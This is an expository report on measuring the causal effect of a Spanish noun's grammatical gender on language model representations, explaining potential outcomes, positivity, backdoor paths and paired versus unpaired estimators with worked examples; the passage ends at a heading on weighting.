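# Individual and average treatment effects of a word's attribute on a language model's representations

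## Words, representations and potential outcomes

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict words from the words around them. To make a prediction, it converts each word of a sentence into a vector, a long list of numbers. Words also have attributes, such as grammatical gender (masculine or feminine) and number (singular or plural), and researchers want to know how much the vector depends on the attribute. One way to measure this is to use the idea of a treatment effect, which comes from the statistics of crop trials and medicine. Researchers change the attribute, keep everything else the same, and subtract one of the two resulting vectors from the other.

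Amini, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax*, explained the method with two Spanish sentences:

- *El programador talentoso escribió el código.*
- *La programadora talentosa escribió el código.*

Both sentences translate as "The talented programmer wrote the code", but the programmer is a man in the first and a woman in the second. A model computes a vector for *programador* in the first sentence. How would that vector differ if the noun had been feminine?

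### The word and its vector

Three words differ between the two sentences, but the question concerns only the change from *programador* to *programadora*. These are two forms of one word, whose dictionary form, or lemma, is *programador*. Inflection is the change of form that marks gender, number or tense. Spanish articles and adjectives agree with their noun in gender and number, so *el* becomes *la* and *talentoso* becomes *talentosa* when the noun becomes feminine. The second *el* stays the same because it belongs to *código*, which is masculine. The noun whose attribute the researcher sets out to change is the focus noun, and the other words change to agree with it.

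Not every noun has both a masculine and a feminine form. The Spanish noun *puente* (bridge), for example, is always masculine. Amini and colleagues therefore measured the effect of gender only on animate nouns, mostly words for people. Number is easier to change, since most nouns have both a singular and a plural.

A contextual representation is the vector that a model computes for a word in a particular sentence. Older systems stored one fixed vector per word, so *banco* had the same vector whether it meant a bank or a bench. BERT, a Google model and one of the three that Amini and colleagues studied, computes a new vector for the word in each sentence. It uses a stack of layers, each of which combines the word's vector with information from the other words. The noun's vector can therefore reflect the article and the adjective as well as the noun's own ending. GPT-2, another of the three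 models, reads from left to right, so its vector for the noun can reflect *el* or *la* but not the adjective, which comes later. In the version of BERT they used, each vector has 768 numbers, and a person can't tell a noun's gender by looking at them.

Researchers usually look for an attribute in a model's representations with a probe, a classifier that predicts the attribute from the representations. To probe for gender, for example, they run many sentences through the model, collect the vectors of the nouns and label each one masculine or feminine. They then train the classifier on some of the vectors and test it on the rest. If it nearly always gets the gender right, the vectors contain information about gender.

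High accuracy does not show how that information got there. Suppose the masculine nouns in a collection of newspaper text appear mostly in reports on football and parliament, and the feminine ones mostly in reports on hospitals and schools. A classifier could then predict a noun's gender fairly well from a vector that recorded only the topic of the sentence, and its accuracy alone would not distinguish this case from one where the noun's gender had shaped the vector. When Amini and colleagues tested probes on sentences that broke such links, accuracy fell. High accuracy also does not show that the model uses gender when it predicts a word, since a classifier can pick up information that the rest of the network does not use.

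The probe lacks a comparison in which the gender changes but the topic stays the same. Statisticians have had a vocabulary for such comparisons for about a century.

### Two outcomes, one of them missing

The textbook section *Problem of causal inference* describes a patient, Joyce, who would live another four years with the standard treatment but only one with a new kind of surgery. Joyce is the unit, the surgery is the treatment, and the two survival times are her potential outcomes. The individual treatment effect of the surgery on Joyce is the difference between these outcomes, one year minus four, which is a loss of three years.

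No doctor could calculate this effect from Joyce's records. If she gets the standard treatment, her doctors will see her live four years but will never see the one year she would have lived after surgery. *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) named the impossibility of observing both outcomes on the same unit the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. The effect exists in the sense that its definition picks out a number, but one of the two outcomes needed to calculate it is always missing.

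Giving one person both treatments in turn does not by itself solve this problem, because the same person at two different times is two units. Imbens and Rubin, in *Causal Inference for Statistics, Social, and Biomedical Sciences*, call it a fundamental mistake to treat them as one. They use the example of taking aspirin for a headache. If someone takes the tablet today and skips it tomorrow, tomorrow's headache may be milder to begin with, or the person may have become less sensitive to aspirin. One can assume that such differences don't matter, but the assumption that two units are alike is not part of the definition of the effect.

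The idea of listing outcomes that nobody will see comes from farming. In *On the Application of Probability Theory to Agricultural Experiments* (Splawa-Neyman, 1990), the English translation of part of a 1923 Polish paper, Jerzy Neyman imagined a field of equal plots and several varieties of a crop. Every plot has a potential yield for every variety, but a farmer can sow only one variety on it. Neyman pictured an urn for each variety, containing one ball per plot with that plot's potential yield written on it. Drawing a ball from one urn removes the balls for the same plot from all the other urns.

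The uncertainty in a comparison of two varieties depends partly on how strongly their yields are correlated across plots, that is, on how far the plots that suit one also suit the other. This correlation cannot be estimated from the data, because we never observe both yields on the same plot. Neyman advised assuming a perfect correlation and accepting that the margin of error would often be too wide.

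Holland considered Rubin's *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies* (1974) the first application of these ideas to the study of causation in general. Rubin concluded that researchers should assign treatments at random whenever they can, but that carefully controlled nonrandomized data are a reasonable and often necessary substitute. In *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies*, Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983) described estimating causal effects as, in a sense, a missing data problem. They also gave the average treatment effect its standard form, E(r₁) − E(r₀), where r₁ is a unit's response with the treatment, r₀ is its response without it, and E is the average over the population.

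The average effect is useful because a researcher can estimate it without seeing both outcomes in any one person. The average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, so the researcher can estimate E(r₁) from one group of people and E(r₀) from another. The table below lists Joyce and three invented patients.

| Patient | Years with surgery | Years with standard treatment | Individual effect of surgery |
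|---|---|---|---|
| Joyce | 1 | 4 | −3 |
| B | 9 | 5 | +4 |
| C | 3 | 5 | −2 |
| D | 7 | 2 | +5 |
| Average | 5 | 4 | +1 |

The average effect is a gain of one year. Suppose the doctors judge well and operate only on B and D, the two patients whom surgery helps. Those two live 8 years on average, while Joyce and C, on the standard treatment, live 4.5. A statistician who sees only these four outcomes will find a difference of 3.5 years in favour of surgery, more than three times the true average effect. This difference is misleading because the patients who had surgery differ from the others in ways that affect survival, just as the masculine nouns in a newspaper may differ from the feminine ones in more than gender. Random assignment removes any systematic difference between the groups, though with only four patients chance could still leave a large one.

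The table also shows that an average can hide individual effects. If D had gained one year instead of five, the average effect would be exactly zero, even though surgery would have changed the length of every patient's life. Holland recounts that Neyman and Ronald Fisher, the founder of modern experimental design, quarreled over this point at the Royal Statistical Society in 1935. Fisher tested the hypothesis that a treatment makes no difference on any plot. Neyman cared about the average over the field, and thought the question of single plots "uninteresting and academic" so long as the averages were equal. Fisher's question matters to anyone who wants to know how gender affects a model's representation of one particular noun.

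### When the unit is a sentence

In the programmer example, the unit is the lemma together with its context, meaning everything that determines the rest of the sentence. The treatment is the gender, and the outcome is the vector that the model computes for the noun. There are again two potential outcomes, a masculine vector and a feminine one. Neither gender is the natural "control", so the order of subtraction is a convention. Amini and colleagues subtract the feminine vector from the masculine one.

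With a language model, a researcher can observe the outcome that is usually missing by running both sentences through the network and recording the vector for each.

Holland set out two conditions that explain why this sequence of tests is allowed here but was a mistake with the aspirin. The response must not depend on when the test happens (temporal stability), and the first test must not change the unit in a way that could affect the second (causal transience). His example was a light switch. Most people who have seen a room before and after the switch is flicked are happy to say what flicking it does, but they would be less sure if the light had been flickering by itself all evening. With physical equipment, a scientist may become very confident that both conditions hold without ever being certain.

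A trained network meets both conditions by construction, provided that its weights stay fixed, no random element is switched on, and each sentence is processed separately. It retains nothing from the previous sentence, so entering the first sentence again should produce the same vector, apart from rounding error in the hardware. In Amini and colleagues' formal definition, the individual effect therefore reduces to a subtraction, with no expected values. For example, with invented vectors of three numbers instead of 768, a masculine vector of (0.8, −0.2, 1.1) and a feminine vector of (0.5, 0.4, 1.1) would give an individual effect of (0.3, −0.6, 0). Unlike a loss of three years, this effect has a direction as well as a size. Neyman's hidden correlation can also be calculated, because both outcomes can now be observed for every unit.

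Observing the individual effect depends on the outcome being the network's own. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem, the effect of a feature of a text on something outside the model, such as how civil a reader finds a comment made at a council meeting. There the individual effect is as unobservable as Joyce's, because a reader who has seen one version of the comment cannot read the other as if they had not seen the first.

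Holland might have objected to this on different grounds. He held that an attribute cannot be a cause, because a unit's attribute can change only if the unit becomes a different unit. On his account, coaching can cause a student to do well in an exam, but being a woman cannot. Whether this objection applies to a noun's gender depends on what the unit is. If the unit is the printed word *programador*, Holland is right, since the feminine form is a different word. If the unit is the lemma in its context, it can take either gender, and a writer can choose which. Imbens and Rubin allow for effects of this kind. They regard "the effect of race" as ill-defined until someone specifies the intervention, and one intervention they accept is changing the ethnicity on a curriculum vitae. Editing a noun's gender is a similar intervention. The effect is then that of the edit the researcher actually made,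 which here changes an article and an adjective along with the noun. Holland's objection still applies to *puente*, which has only one gender.

The hard part is producing the second sentence. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models and Causal Inference in Collaboration*, list comparing a model's behaviour on an original text and an altered one among the standard ways to study what drives its output. The comparison measures the intended effect only if the text is altered correctly. Feldman and colleagues altered their texts by adjusting a language model's internal activations while it wrote. They warn that this is rarely "surgical" because features that tend to accompany the intended one change as well, so the results are not true counterfactuals. Gender in Spanish is a far narrower target than civility, and the rules of agreement determine which words must change. Even so,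 when a native speaker checked 100 sentences that Amini and colleagues had altered by program, for gender or for number, only 73 were correct. When the second sentence is wrong, the subtraction is still exact, but it gives the effect of a different change from the one intended.

The other difficulty is choosing which sentences to average over. A single subtraction describes one programmer in one sentence, so a claim about Spanish, or about the model, requires an average over many. In medicine the population is usually a definite group of patients, and the average effect in older patients may not hold in younger ones. Sentences have no such obvious population. A researcher could take them from newspapers, the web or templates, and could count every noun once or give common nouns more weight. The network can process any of these collections, and each may give a different average.

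## Defining the effect for one word in one sentence

When *programador* becomes *programadora*, some other parts of the sentence have to change and the rest should stay the same. Amini and colleagues drew a causal graph to determine which parts should change. In a causal graph, an arrow runs from each variable to the ones it directly affects. Their graph starts with what the writer means and ends with the network's vector.

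### The causal graph

| Variable | Value in the masculine sentence | What directly affects it |
|---|---|---|
| U, the intended meaning | A talented man who programs wrote the code | Nothing in the graph |
| L, the lemma of the focus noun | *programador* | U |
| G, the gender of the focus noun | Masculine | U and L |
| Z, the context | The other lemmas, the gender and number of *código*, and the focus noun's own number | U |
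| F, the word forms | *El programador talentoso escribió el código* | L, G and Z |
| R, the representation | The vector for *programador* | F |

Two arrows lead into the gender. One comes from the meaning, since a writer with a woman in mind will usually write *programadora*. The other comes from the lemma, since some nouns, such as *puente*, have only one gender. A single arrow leads into the representation, from the word forms. The network receives only the text, so the writer's meaning can affect the representation only through the words.

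Drawn out in full, the graph has a lemma and a form for each of the six words, but it does not have a gender for each. Amini and colleagues keep a "minimal list" of grammatical features, which leaves out any feature that a word takes over from another word. Here the list has two entries, one for *programador* and one for *código*. To find out which entry governs which word, they use a dependency tree, a diagram that links each word to the word it depends on grammatically. The first *el* and *talentoso* depend on *programador*, while the second *el* depends on *código*. The probability of the whole sentence then breaks up into steps:

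p(meaning) × p(lemmas, minimal list | meaning) × p(form of word 1 | its lemma, the features that govern it) × … × p(form of word 6 | its lemma, the features that govern it)

The writer picks lemmas and features to express an intended meaning, and the grammar then determines the form of each word. *Talentoso*, for example, gets its form from its own lemma and from the gender and number of *programador*.

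The adjective has no gender of its own on the list, so a researcher working within the graph cannot make the noun feminine and leave the adjective masculine. The changes to the article and the adjective are therefore part of the treatment. To measure the contribution of the noun's ending alone, a researcher would have to run the model on a phrase like *el programadora talentoso*, which is ungrammatical and is a different edit for the same attribute.

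The minimal list also makes the comparison possible. *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (2022), which studies how a text's attributes affect a later outcome, points out that an attribute has a probability of either 0 or 1 given the whole text. If the context contained the exact word *talentosa*, the noun could only be feminine, and there would be no masculine sentence to compare it with. Amini and colleagues avoid this by recording only the adjective's lemma in the context.

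They list only gender and number, the two features they studied. The lemma, gender and context determine the sentence completely only if the context also includes information such as the verb's tense and the word order.

### Setting the gender

In the earlier newspaper example, a noun's gender is correlated with the topic. If half the sentences are about football, and the focus noun is masculine in 90% of those and 30% of the others, then a researcher who collects the sentences with masculine focus nouns will get a sample that is 75% about football.

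The do-operator, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced, describes a change to the gender alone. Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, defines it as replacing the function that normally sets a variable with a constant, while keeping the rest of the model unchanged. On the graph, this erases the arrows into the variable. Under do(G = masculine), the arrows from the meaning and the lemma to the gender disappear, and every focus noun in the newspaper becomes masculine. The share of sentences about football stays at 50%, because changing a noun's gender does not change the topic. The arrow from the gender to the word forms also stays, so the article and the adjective still agree with the noun.

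The do-operator changes the gender of *programador* in *El programador talentoso escribió el código* and leaves the writer's other choices as they were, whether or not anyone would have written the resulting feminine sentence. If the writer had been thinking of a woman, they might have picked a different adjective or mentioned something other than the code, so the result does not predict what they would have written.

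### From expected values to a subtraction

Amini and colleagues first write the individual treatment effect as a difference between two expected values. In this report's notation, with h for the representation, ℓ for the lemma and z for the context, it is:

Δ(ℓ, z) = E[h | G = masculine, L = ℓ, Z = z] − E[h | G = feminine, L = ℓ, Z = z]

The first term is the average vector over all cases in which the noun is masculine, the lemma is ℓ and the context is z. The formula contains no do-operator. With the lemma and the context held fixed, nothing that normally accompanies gender is free to vary, so observing a masculine noun and making it masculine come to the same thing. (An average over many sentences needs a correction called backdoor adjustment to get the same protection.)

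To calculate the first term, take each possible sentence f, multiply its vector by the probability of that sentence given the gender, lemma and context, and add up the results:

E[h | masculine, ℓ, z] = Σ p(f | masculine, ℓ, z) × h(f)

But the gender, lemma and context together allow only one sentence. It has probability 1, every other sentence has probability 0, and the sum shrinks to a single vector, h(masculine, ℓ, z). The feminine term shrinks in the same way, which leaves:

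Δ(ℓ, z) = h(masculine, ℓ, z) − h(feminine, ℓ, z)

The derivation requires the grammar to determine the sentence and the sentence to determine the vector. A trained network with no random element switched on meets the second requirement, but a language may not meet the first. Spanish speakers call a female judge either *la juez* or *la jueza*, so "feminine" does not determine a single sentence for that lemma. The researcher has to choose one form and use it throughout. Hernán and Robins (2024), in *Causal Inference*, describe the same problem in medicine. Zeus might survive a heart transplant if Asclepios operates and die if Hygieia does, so the effect of a transplant on Zeus is not well defined until someone specifies the surgeon.

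In most fields, a difference between two conditional expectations is an average effect for a group, not an individual effect. Vegetabile (2021), in *On the Distinction Between "Conditional Average Treatment Effects" and "Individual Treatment Effects"*, complains that researchers often confuse the two. Suppose two patients have identical medical records, but a drug adds five years to the life of one and takes a year from the other because of some unrecorded difference. The average effect for patients with that record is a gain of two years, even though the drug harms the second patient. Vegetabile constructs a case of this kind, in which an unobserved variable changes how the treatment works. A network has no such variable because the gender, lemma and context determine its entire input, so the average is taken over a single case and equals the individual effect.

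### Other outcomes

The focus noun's vector is one possible outcome. Amini and colleagues note that h can be any function of the word forms, and the subtraction works the same way for every such function.

The effect can instead be measured on the vector of another word, such as the article or the adjective. In a model that processes text from left to right, like GPT-2, some of these effects are exactly zero. If the sentence began with *Ayer* (yesterday), the vector for *Ayer* would be the same in both versions, because the model computes it before processing any word that changes.

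Another option is the vector at a masked position. BERT and RoBERTa, the third model in the study, learn by filling in words hidden behind a mask. A researcher can mask the focus noun, change the gender of the article, the adjective and any other word that agrees with it, and compare the two vectors at the mask. The noun's ending can't contribute to this effect because the network never receives it, so any difference must come from the words that were changed.

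The outcome can also be a single number, such as the logarithm of the probability the model gives to a particular word. Suppose the researcher masks the adjective, and the model gives the word for "beautiful" a probability of 0.01 when the noun is masculine and 0.04 when it is feminine. The individual effect is ln 0.01 − ln 0.04, or about −1.4, and the minus sign means the adjective is more likely with the feminine noun. Amini and colleagues add the probabilities of *hermoso* and *hermosa* before taking the logarithm, because they wanted to know which adjectives the model associates with each gender. Without this step, the effect would mostly reflect that feminine nouns take feminine adjectives.

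The last possibility they mention is the model's output on a downstream task, such as translation or classification.

### Nouns with only one gender

None of this works for *puente* because, as Amini and colleagues explain, it violates a condition called positivity. Each value of the treatment must have a probability above zero for every kind of unit in the study. In the notation used here, p(G = g | ℓ, z) must be greater than zero for both genders and every lemma and context the researcher wants to include.

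In medicine, the condition fails when some patients could never have received one of the treatments. Hernán and Robins give the example of doctors who transplant a heart into every patient in critical condition. The data then include no critical patients without a transplant, so they cannot show how such patients would have fared. Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, use the example of the effect of pregnancy on heart disease among everyone living in the United States, many of whom cannot become pregnant. Calculating a conditional expectation requires dividing by the probability of the event conditioned on, so the expectation is undefined when that probability is zero. The probability that *puente* is feminine is zero, so the second term of Δ is undefined.

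A doctor who wants to know about untreated critical patients has a clear question but lacks the data. For the bridge, a researcher could easily get data by typing *la puente* into BERT and recording the vector, but it isn't clear whether that vector would represent a feminine bridge or a bridge with a grammatical mistake in front of it. No fact about Spanish decides between the two. A correct feminine sentence would require a different noun, and the researcher would then be comparing two lemmas.

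Among the remedies Zivich and colleagues list for a failure of positivity, the simplest is to restrict the population to units that could have had either treatment. Hernán and Robins likewise note that positivity is needed only for the values present in the population. Restricting the population to animate nouns nearly achieves positivity for gender, but some animate nouns also have a fixed gender, such as *víctima* (victim), which is feminine even when the victim is a man.

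*Madre* (mother) and *padre* (father) are a harder case. They are different words, each with its own gender, so strictly they have the same problem as *puente*. Amini and colleagues assume that the two share a hypothetical lemma for parenthood, which becomes *madre* in the feminine and *padre* in the masculine. This assumption is convenient, but *padre* also means a priest, and its plural, *padres*, can mean parents of both sexes. *Madre* and *madres* don't have these meanings. When the researcher subtracts one word's vector from the other's, the result includes these differences in meaning as well as gender, and the formula doesn't separate them.

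Positivity can also fail because of the context. *Programador* has both a singular and a plural, but in *dos programadores* (two programmers) the numeral *dos* rules out the singular. The condition therefore applies to each combination of lemma and context.

### What can be asked about inanimate nouns

Researchers have found other ways to study what difference the gender of inanimate nouns makes. For its effect on a model's word vectors, Amini and colleagues refer readers to *How does Grammatical Gender Affect Noun Representations in Gender-Marking Languages?* (Gonen, Kementchedjhieva and Goldberg, 2019), which used older, fixed word vectors to compare pairs of inanimate nouns in Italian and German. Italian pairs with the same gender had an average similarity of 0.442, on a scale where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction, and pairs with different genders averaged 0.385. Nouns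 of the same gender might have happened to be closer in meaning, so Gonen and colleagues also checked the English translations of the same pairs. The gap was 0.057 in Italian but only 0.009 in English. For the German pairs, it was 0.076 in German and 0.043 in English.

Gonen and colleagues suspected that the effect came from the words that agree with the noun. The Italian noun *viaggio* (journey) appears with masculine adjectives and *gita* (trip) with feminine ones, so a model that learns from neighbouring words will place their representations further apart. When Gonen and colleagues removed the gender marks from the neighbouring words before training, the effect disappeared. This is also an intervention, but on the training text. It avoids the problem with *puente* because the noun keeps its gender.

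In *The Causal Influence of Grammatical Gender on Distributional Semantics*, Stańczak, Du and colleagues (2023) studied whether a noun's gender influences how people think about the object it names, as some psychologists believe. Boroditsky and Schmidt had reported that German speakers, whose word for a bridge is feminine, described bridges with stereotypically feminine adjectives, while Spanish speakers chose stereotypically masculine ones. Later studies failed to replicate this. Stańczak and colleagues looked for the same pattern in Wikipedia articles in German, Hebrew, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish.

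An earlier study by Williams and colleagues, *On the Relationships Between the Grammatical Genders of Inanimate Nouns* (2020), had already found a correlation between nouns' genders and the adjectives that describe them. The correlation could have another source. If a noun's meaning influences its gender, and also influences which adjectives suit it, then gender and adjectives will go together even if neither affects the other. Stańczak and colleagues therefore drew a graph with three variables, in which arrows run from meaning to gender, from meaning to adjectives, and from gender to adjectives. They wanted to measure the last arrow alone. To do so, they set the gender to g and averaged over the meanings n of all the nouns:

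p(adjective | do(G = g)) = Σ p(adjective | g, n) × p(n)

They then converted the adjectives to their lemmas, so that agreement could not produce the result, and measured how much knowing the noun's gender reduces uncertainty about the adjective. The reduction was between 0.24 and 0.55 bits before adjusting for meaning, depending on the language and on how they represented meaning, and fell below 0.001 bits in every case after the adjustment. The remainder was still statistically distinguishable from the result of shuffling the gender labels, but they considered it too small to matter.

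The formula seems to need the adjectives that Spanish speakers would use if *puente* ("bridge") were feminine, which can't be observed because the noun is masculine. Stańczak and colleagues estimated them with a statistical model that predicts adjectives from a noun's gender and a list of 200 numbers representing its meaning. After learning from many nouns, the model can make predictions for combinations of gender and meaning that never occur. Zivich and colleagues describe this kind of extrapolation as a legitimate way to handle missing combinations, but it requires assuming that the statistical model has the right form. That is a strong assumption here, because every noun in the data has a single gender and there were fewer than a thousand nouns per language. A flexible model could therefore attribute differences to a noun's meaning that were really due to its gender. The study is good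 evidence that the raw correlation exaggerates the influence of gender on adjectives, but weaker evidence about what Spanish speakers would say if *puente* were feminine.

Stańczak and colleagues note other limits, including that their nouns were common ones and that a noun's sound can also influence its gender. Their outcome is the adjectives people write, but a language model's vector for a noun could depend heavily on gender even if gender had never affected any speaker's choice of adjective.

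### Sentences that almost nobody writes

Between the programmer, who could easily be either a man or a woman, and the bridge, which has no choice of gender, there are sentences that are possible but very unlikely. Amini and colleagues give this pair:

- *La mujer dio a luz a 6 bebés.* (The woman gave birth to 6 babies.)
- *El hombre dio a luz a 6 bebés.* (The man gave birth to 6 babies.)

*Mujer* and *hombre*, like *madre* and *padre*, need an invented common lemma. Given that lemma, the second sentence is grammatical and meaningful. It also has nonzero probability, since it could appear in a novel, a joke or a report about a transgender man. Positivity therefore holds in the strict sense, and Δ has a value. But in ordinary text, the focus noun in this context is almost always feminine.

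Amini and colleagues keep such pairs. They call the second sentence "semantically odd and unlikely, but still meaningful", and they consider the oddness useful because it breaks the usual link between grammatical gender and the topic of the sentence. *Counter-GAP* (2023) is a dataset for testing whether models treat male and female pronouns differently. Its creators swapped the genders in English texts and asked annotators to discard any result that contradicted common sense, such as a historical figure with the wrong gender. *Counter-GAP* tests whether a model correctly works out whom a pronoun refers to, and an absurd text may no longer have a correct answer. Amini and colleagues avoid this problem because they compare the model's vectors, which does not require a correct answer.

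Zivich and colleagues mention a similar case in medicine, that of penicillin and patients who are allergic to it. Doctors occasionally give these patients penicillin by mistake, so their probability of receiving it is above zero, but it takes medical judgement to decide whether anyone needs to know the drug's average effect in a population that includes them.

How to judge the sentence about the man with six babies depends on what the researcher wants to learn. It is one of the best sentences for studying how the network combines conflicting clues, because its article and noun are masculine but everything after them suggests a woman. Unlike the vector for the programmer's sentence, where the clues never conflict, this vector may show which clue has more influence.

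The pair is much less helpful for measuring how gender affects representations in ordinary text, because its two sentences differ in plausibility as well as gender. The feminine version is unusual only in the number of babies, while the masculine version is unexpected from the verb onwards. A network trained to predict words may well represent a noun differently when the words around it are so improbable. Subtracting one representation from the other would include this difference in the measured effect of gender. The difference would also rarely arise in practice, since hardly any text contains the masculine version.

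A researcher could check how much the oddness of the sentence contributes to Δ by putting the same two nouns into a neutral sentence, such as one about buying bread, and calculating Δ again. If the two effects were nearly the same, the oddness would have contributed little. If they were far apart, it would be misleading to report the effect of gender on this noun without naming the context. Leaving out every implausible pair would avoid the problem, but a researcher would have to choose a cutoff for implausibility, and the effect would then describe only contexts that suit both genders. If every pair is kept, an average over a corpus gives the birth sentence the same weight as any other sentence, however rarely people write its masculine version.

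## Averaging the effect over a corpus

To find out how much a model's representations depend on gender in general, a researcher averages the individual effect Δ(ℓ, z) over many lemmas and contexts. The result is the average treatment effect, written ψ. Amini and colleagues define it with the do-operator:

ψ = E[h | do(G = masculine)] − E[h | do(G = feminine)]

Given two copies of a corpus, one with every focus noun masculine and one with every focus noun feminine, ψ is the average vector of the focus nouns in the masculine copy minus their average vector in the feminine copy. Both copies contain the same lemmas in the same contexts, so any difference between the averages comes from the change of gender.

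The real corpus contains both masculine and feminine nouns, and the definition alone does not give a way to calculate ψ from it.

### From the definition to a formula

On Amini and colleagues' causal graph, the effect of gender runs along the arrows from gender to the word forms and from the word forms to the vector. Gender and the vector are also connected by backdoor paths, which start with an arrow pointing into the gender. The proof of their Proposition 1 names two:

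- gender ← meaning → lemma → word forms → vector
- gender ← meaning → context → word forms → vector

The path through the lemma exists because a writer's meaning affects both the gender and the choice of noun. If writers mention nurses more often when they have women in mind, the word for "nurse" will make up more of the feminine nouns than of the masculine ones. The vectors of the feminine nouns will then differ from those of the masculine nouns partly because "nurse" and "programmer" are different words. The path through the context works the same way, for example when masculine nouns appear more often in football reports.

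A researcher can block a path by comparing only cases that have the same value of a variable on it. Among sentences with the same lemma, for example, a noun's gender no longer carries information about which lemma it is. Under Pearl's backdoor criterion, a set of variables is sufficient if it blocks every backdoor path and includes nothing that the treatment affects. Here the lemma blocks one of the two paths and the context blocks the other.

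The graph's arrow from lemma to gender, which represents nouns like *puente*, creates two more backdoor paths that the proof does not list:

- gender ← lemma → word forms → vector
- gender ← lemma ← meaning → context → word forms → vector

The lemma lies on both paths, so holding it fixed blocks them too. Holding a variable fixed can open a new path only if two arrows on a path meet at that variable. The lemma and the context each have only one arrow pointing to them, so holding them fixed opens no new path.

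The rest of the derivation takes four lines. For either gender g, with each sum running over all combinations of lemma and context:

1. E[h | do(g)] = Σ p(ℓ, z | do(g)) × E[h | do(g), ℓ, z]
2. = Σ p(ℓ, z) × E[h | do(g), ℓ, z]
3. = Σ p(ℓ, z) × E[h | g, ℓ, z]
4. = Σ p(ℓ, z) × h(g, ℓ, z)

Line 1 splits the overall average into averages for each combination of lemma and context, weighted by how common the combination is after the edit. Line 2 replaces these weights with those from before the edit. The two sets of weights are equal because no arrow leads from gender to the lemma or the context, so editing the gender changes neither.

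Line 3 removes the do-operator from the expectation. Since the lemma and context block every backdoor path, the expectation is the same whether the noun was already masculine or an editor made it so. This line also requires positivity. Line 4 replaces the expected value with a single vector, as was done for the individual effect.

Subtracting the feminine version of line 4 from the masculine version gives:

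ψ = Σ p(ℓ, z) × [h(masculine, ℓ, z) − h(feminine, ℓ, z)] = E[Δ(ℓ, z)]

The average effect is therefore the average of the individual effects. Compare this with the average vector of the nouns that already have gender g in the archive:

E[h | G = g] = Σ p(ℓ, z | g) × h(g, ℓ, z)

The vectors are the same as in line 4, and only the weights differ. Both genders share one set of weights in ψ, but each has its own in the archive because masculine and feminine nouns tend to be different nouns in different contexts.

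### Two estimators

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) urge researchers who study the inside of language models to distinguish an estimand from an estimator in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. An estimand is the quantity that would answer the question, and an estimator is a procedure for approximating it from data. Here ψ is the estimand, and Amini and colleagues compare two estimators of it.

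The paired estimator needs a counterfactual sentence for every sentence in the corpus. The researcher runs both versions through the model, subtracts the feminine vector from the masculine one, whichever was the original, and averages the results over all N sentences:

paired estimate = (1/N) × Σ Δ(ℓₙ, zₙ)

Computing the unpaired difference requires no new sentences. The researcher averages the vectors of the masculine nouns in the corpus, then subtracts the average for the feminine nouns. Amini and colleagues call this the naïve estimator. As the corpus grows, it approaches E[h | G = masculine] − E[h | G = feminine], which they call the average correlational effect.

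To see how this quantity relates to the effect of gender, take the sentences whose focus noun is masculine and imagine that an editor makes those nouns feminine. Their average vector would then be E[h(feminine, ℓ, z) | G = masculine]. Subtracting this quantity and adding it back leaves the total unchanged:

E[h | G = masculine] − E[h | G = feminine]

= E[h(masculine, ℓ, z) | G = masculine] − E[h(feminine, ℓ, z) | G = feminine]

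= E[h(masculine, ℓ, z) − h(feminine, ℓ, z) | G = masculine] + { E[h(feminine, ℓ, z) | G = masculine] − E[h(feminine, ℓ, z) | G = feminine] }

The part before the braces is the average effect among masculine nouns, and the part in braces is the selection term. The selection term compares feminine vectors with feminine vectors, so gender cannot account for it. It is non-zero only if the sentences with masculine nouns differ from the others in lemma or context.

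The same arithmetic applies, with ordinary numbers, to the four patients from the first section. The two who had surgery gained 4.5 years from it on average. Without surgery they would have lived 3.5 years, one year less than the other two patients. Adding the selection term of −1 year to the gain of 4.5 years gives the misleading difference of 3.5 years.

### A worked example

Suppose a corpus has ten sentences, five about a nurse (*enfermero* or *enfermera*) and five about a programmer. Each vector has two numbers, and to keep the example small, they don't depend on the context.

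| Lemma | Masculine sentences | Feminine sentences | Masculine vector | Feminine vector | Effect Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 1 | 4 | (2, 0) | (0, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Programmer | 4 | 1 | (1, 3) | (0, 3) | (1, 0) |

The second number distinguishes the two professions and does not depend on gender. The first changes with gender, by 2 for the nurse and by 1 for the programmer.

The paired estimator uses all ten sentences, whatever gender each one started with. Five have an effect of (2, 0) and five have an effect of (1, 0), so

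ψ = [5 × (2, 0) + 5 × (1, 0)] ÷ 10 = (1.5, 0)

For the unpaired difference, the averages are:

- Masculine nouns: [1 × (2, 0) + 4 × (1, 3)] ÷ 5 = (1.2, 2.4)
- Feminine nouns: [4 × (0, 0) + 1 × (0, 3)] ÷ 5 = (0, 0.6)

The difference is (1.2, 1.8). Its larger component is the second number, which gender does not affect.

The 1.8 comes from the selection term in the decomposition. Among the masculine sentences, one has an effect of (2, 0) and four have an effect of (1, 0), so their average effect is (1.2, 0). If an editor made those five nouns feminine, their average vector would be [1 × (0, 0) + 4 × (0, 3)] ÷ 5 = (0, 2.4). The nouns that were originally feminine average (0, 0.6), so the selection term is (0, 1.8). This difference arises because most of the masculine nouns refer to programmers and most of the feminine ones refer to nurses.

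The unpaired difference is also wrong in its first number, which is 1.2 instead of 1.5. This error arises because the effect is smaller for programmers, who make up most of the masculine sentences, and not because of selection. The average effect is (1.2, 0) among the masculine sentences and (1.8, 0) among the feminine ones. Since the corpus has five sentences of each gender, ψ is halfway between them, at (1.5, 0).

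Researchers often care more about the direction of such a vector than its length, for instance when they want to remove gender from a model's representations. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how closely their directions agree. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Here it is 1.8 ÷ (1.5 × 2.16), or about 0.55, so the angle is 56 degrees. Removing the unpaired direction from this model's vectors would remove more information about profession than about gender.

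Even ten million sentences in the same proportions would give the same (1.2, 1.8). The unpaired difference would equal ψ if each noun were masculine in the same share of its sentences, because the masculine and feminine groups would then contain the same mix of nurses and programmers.

### Correcting the unpaired difference with weights

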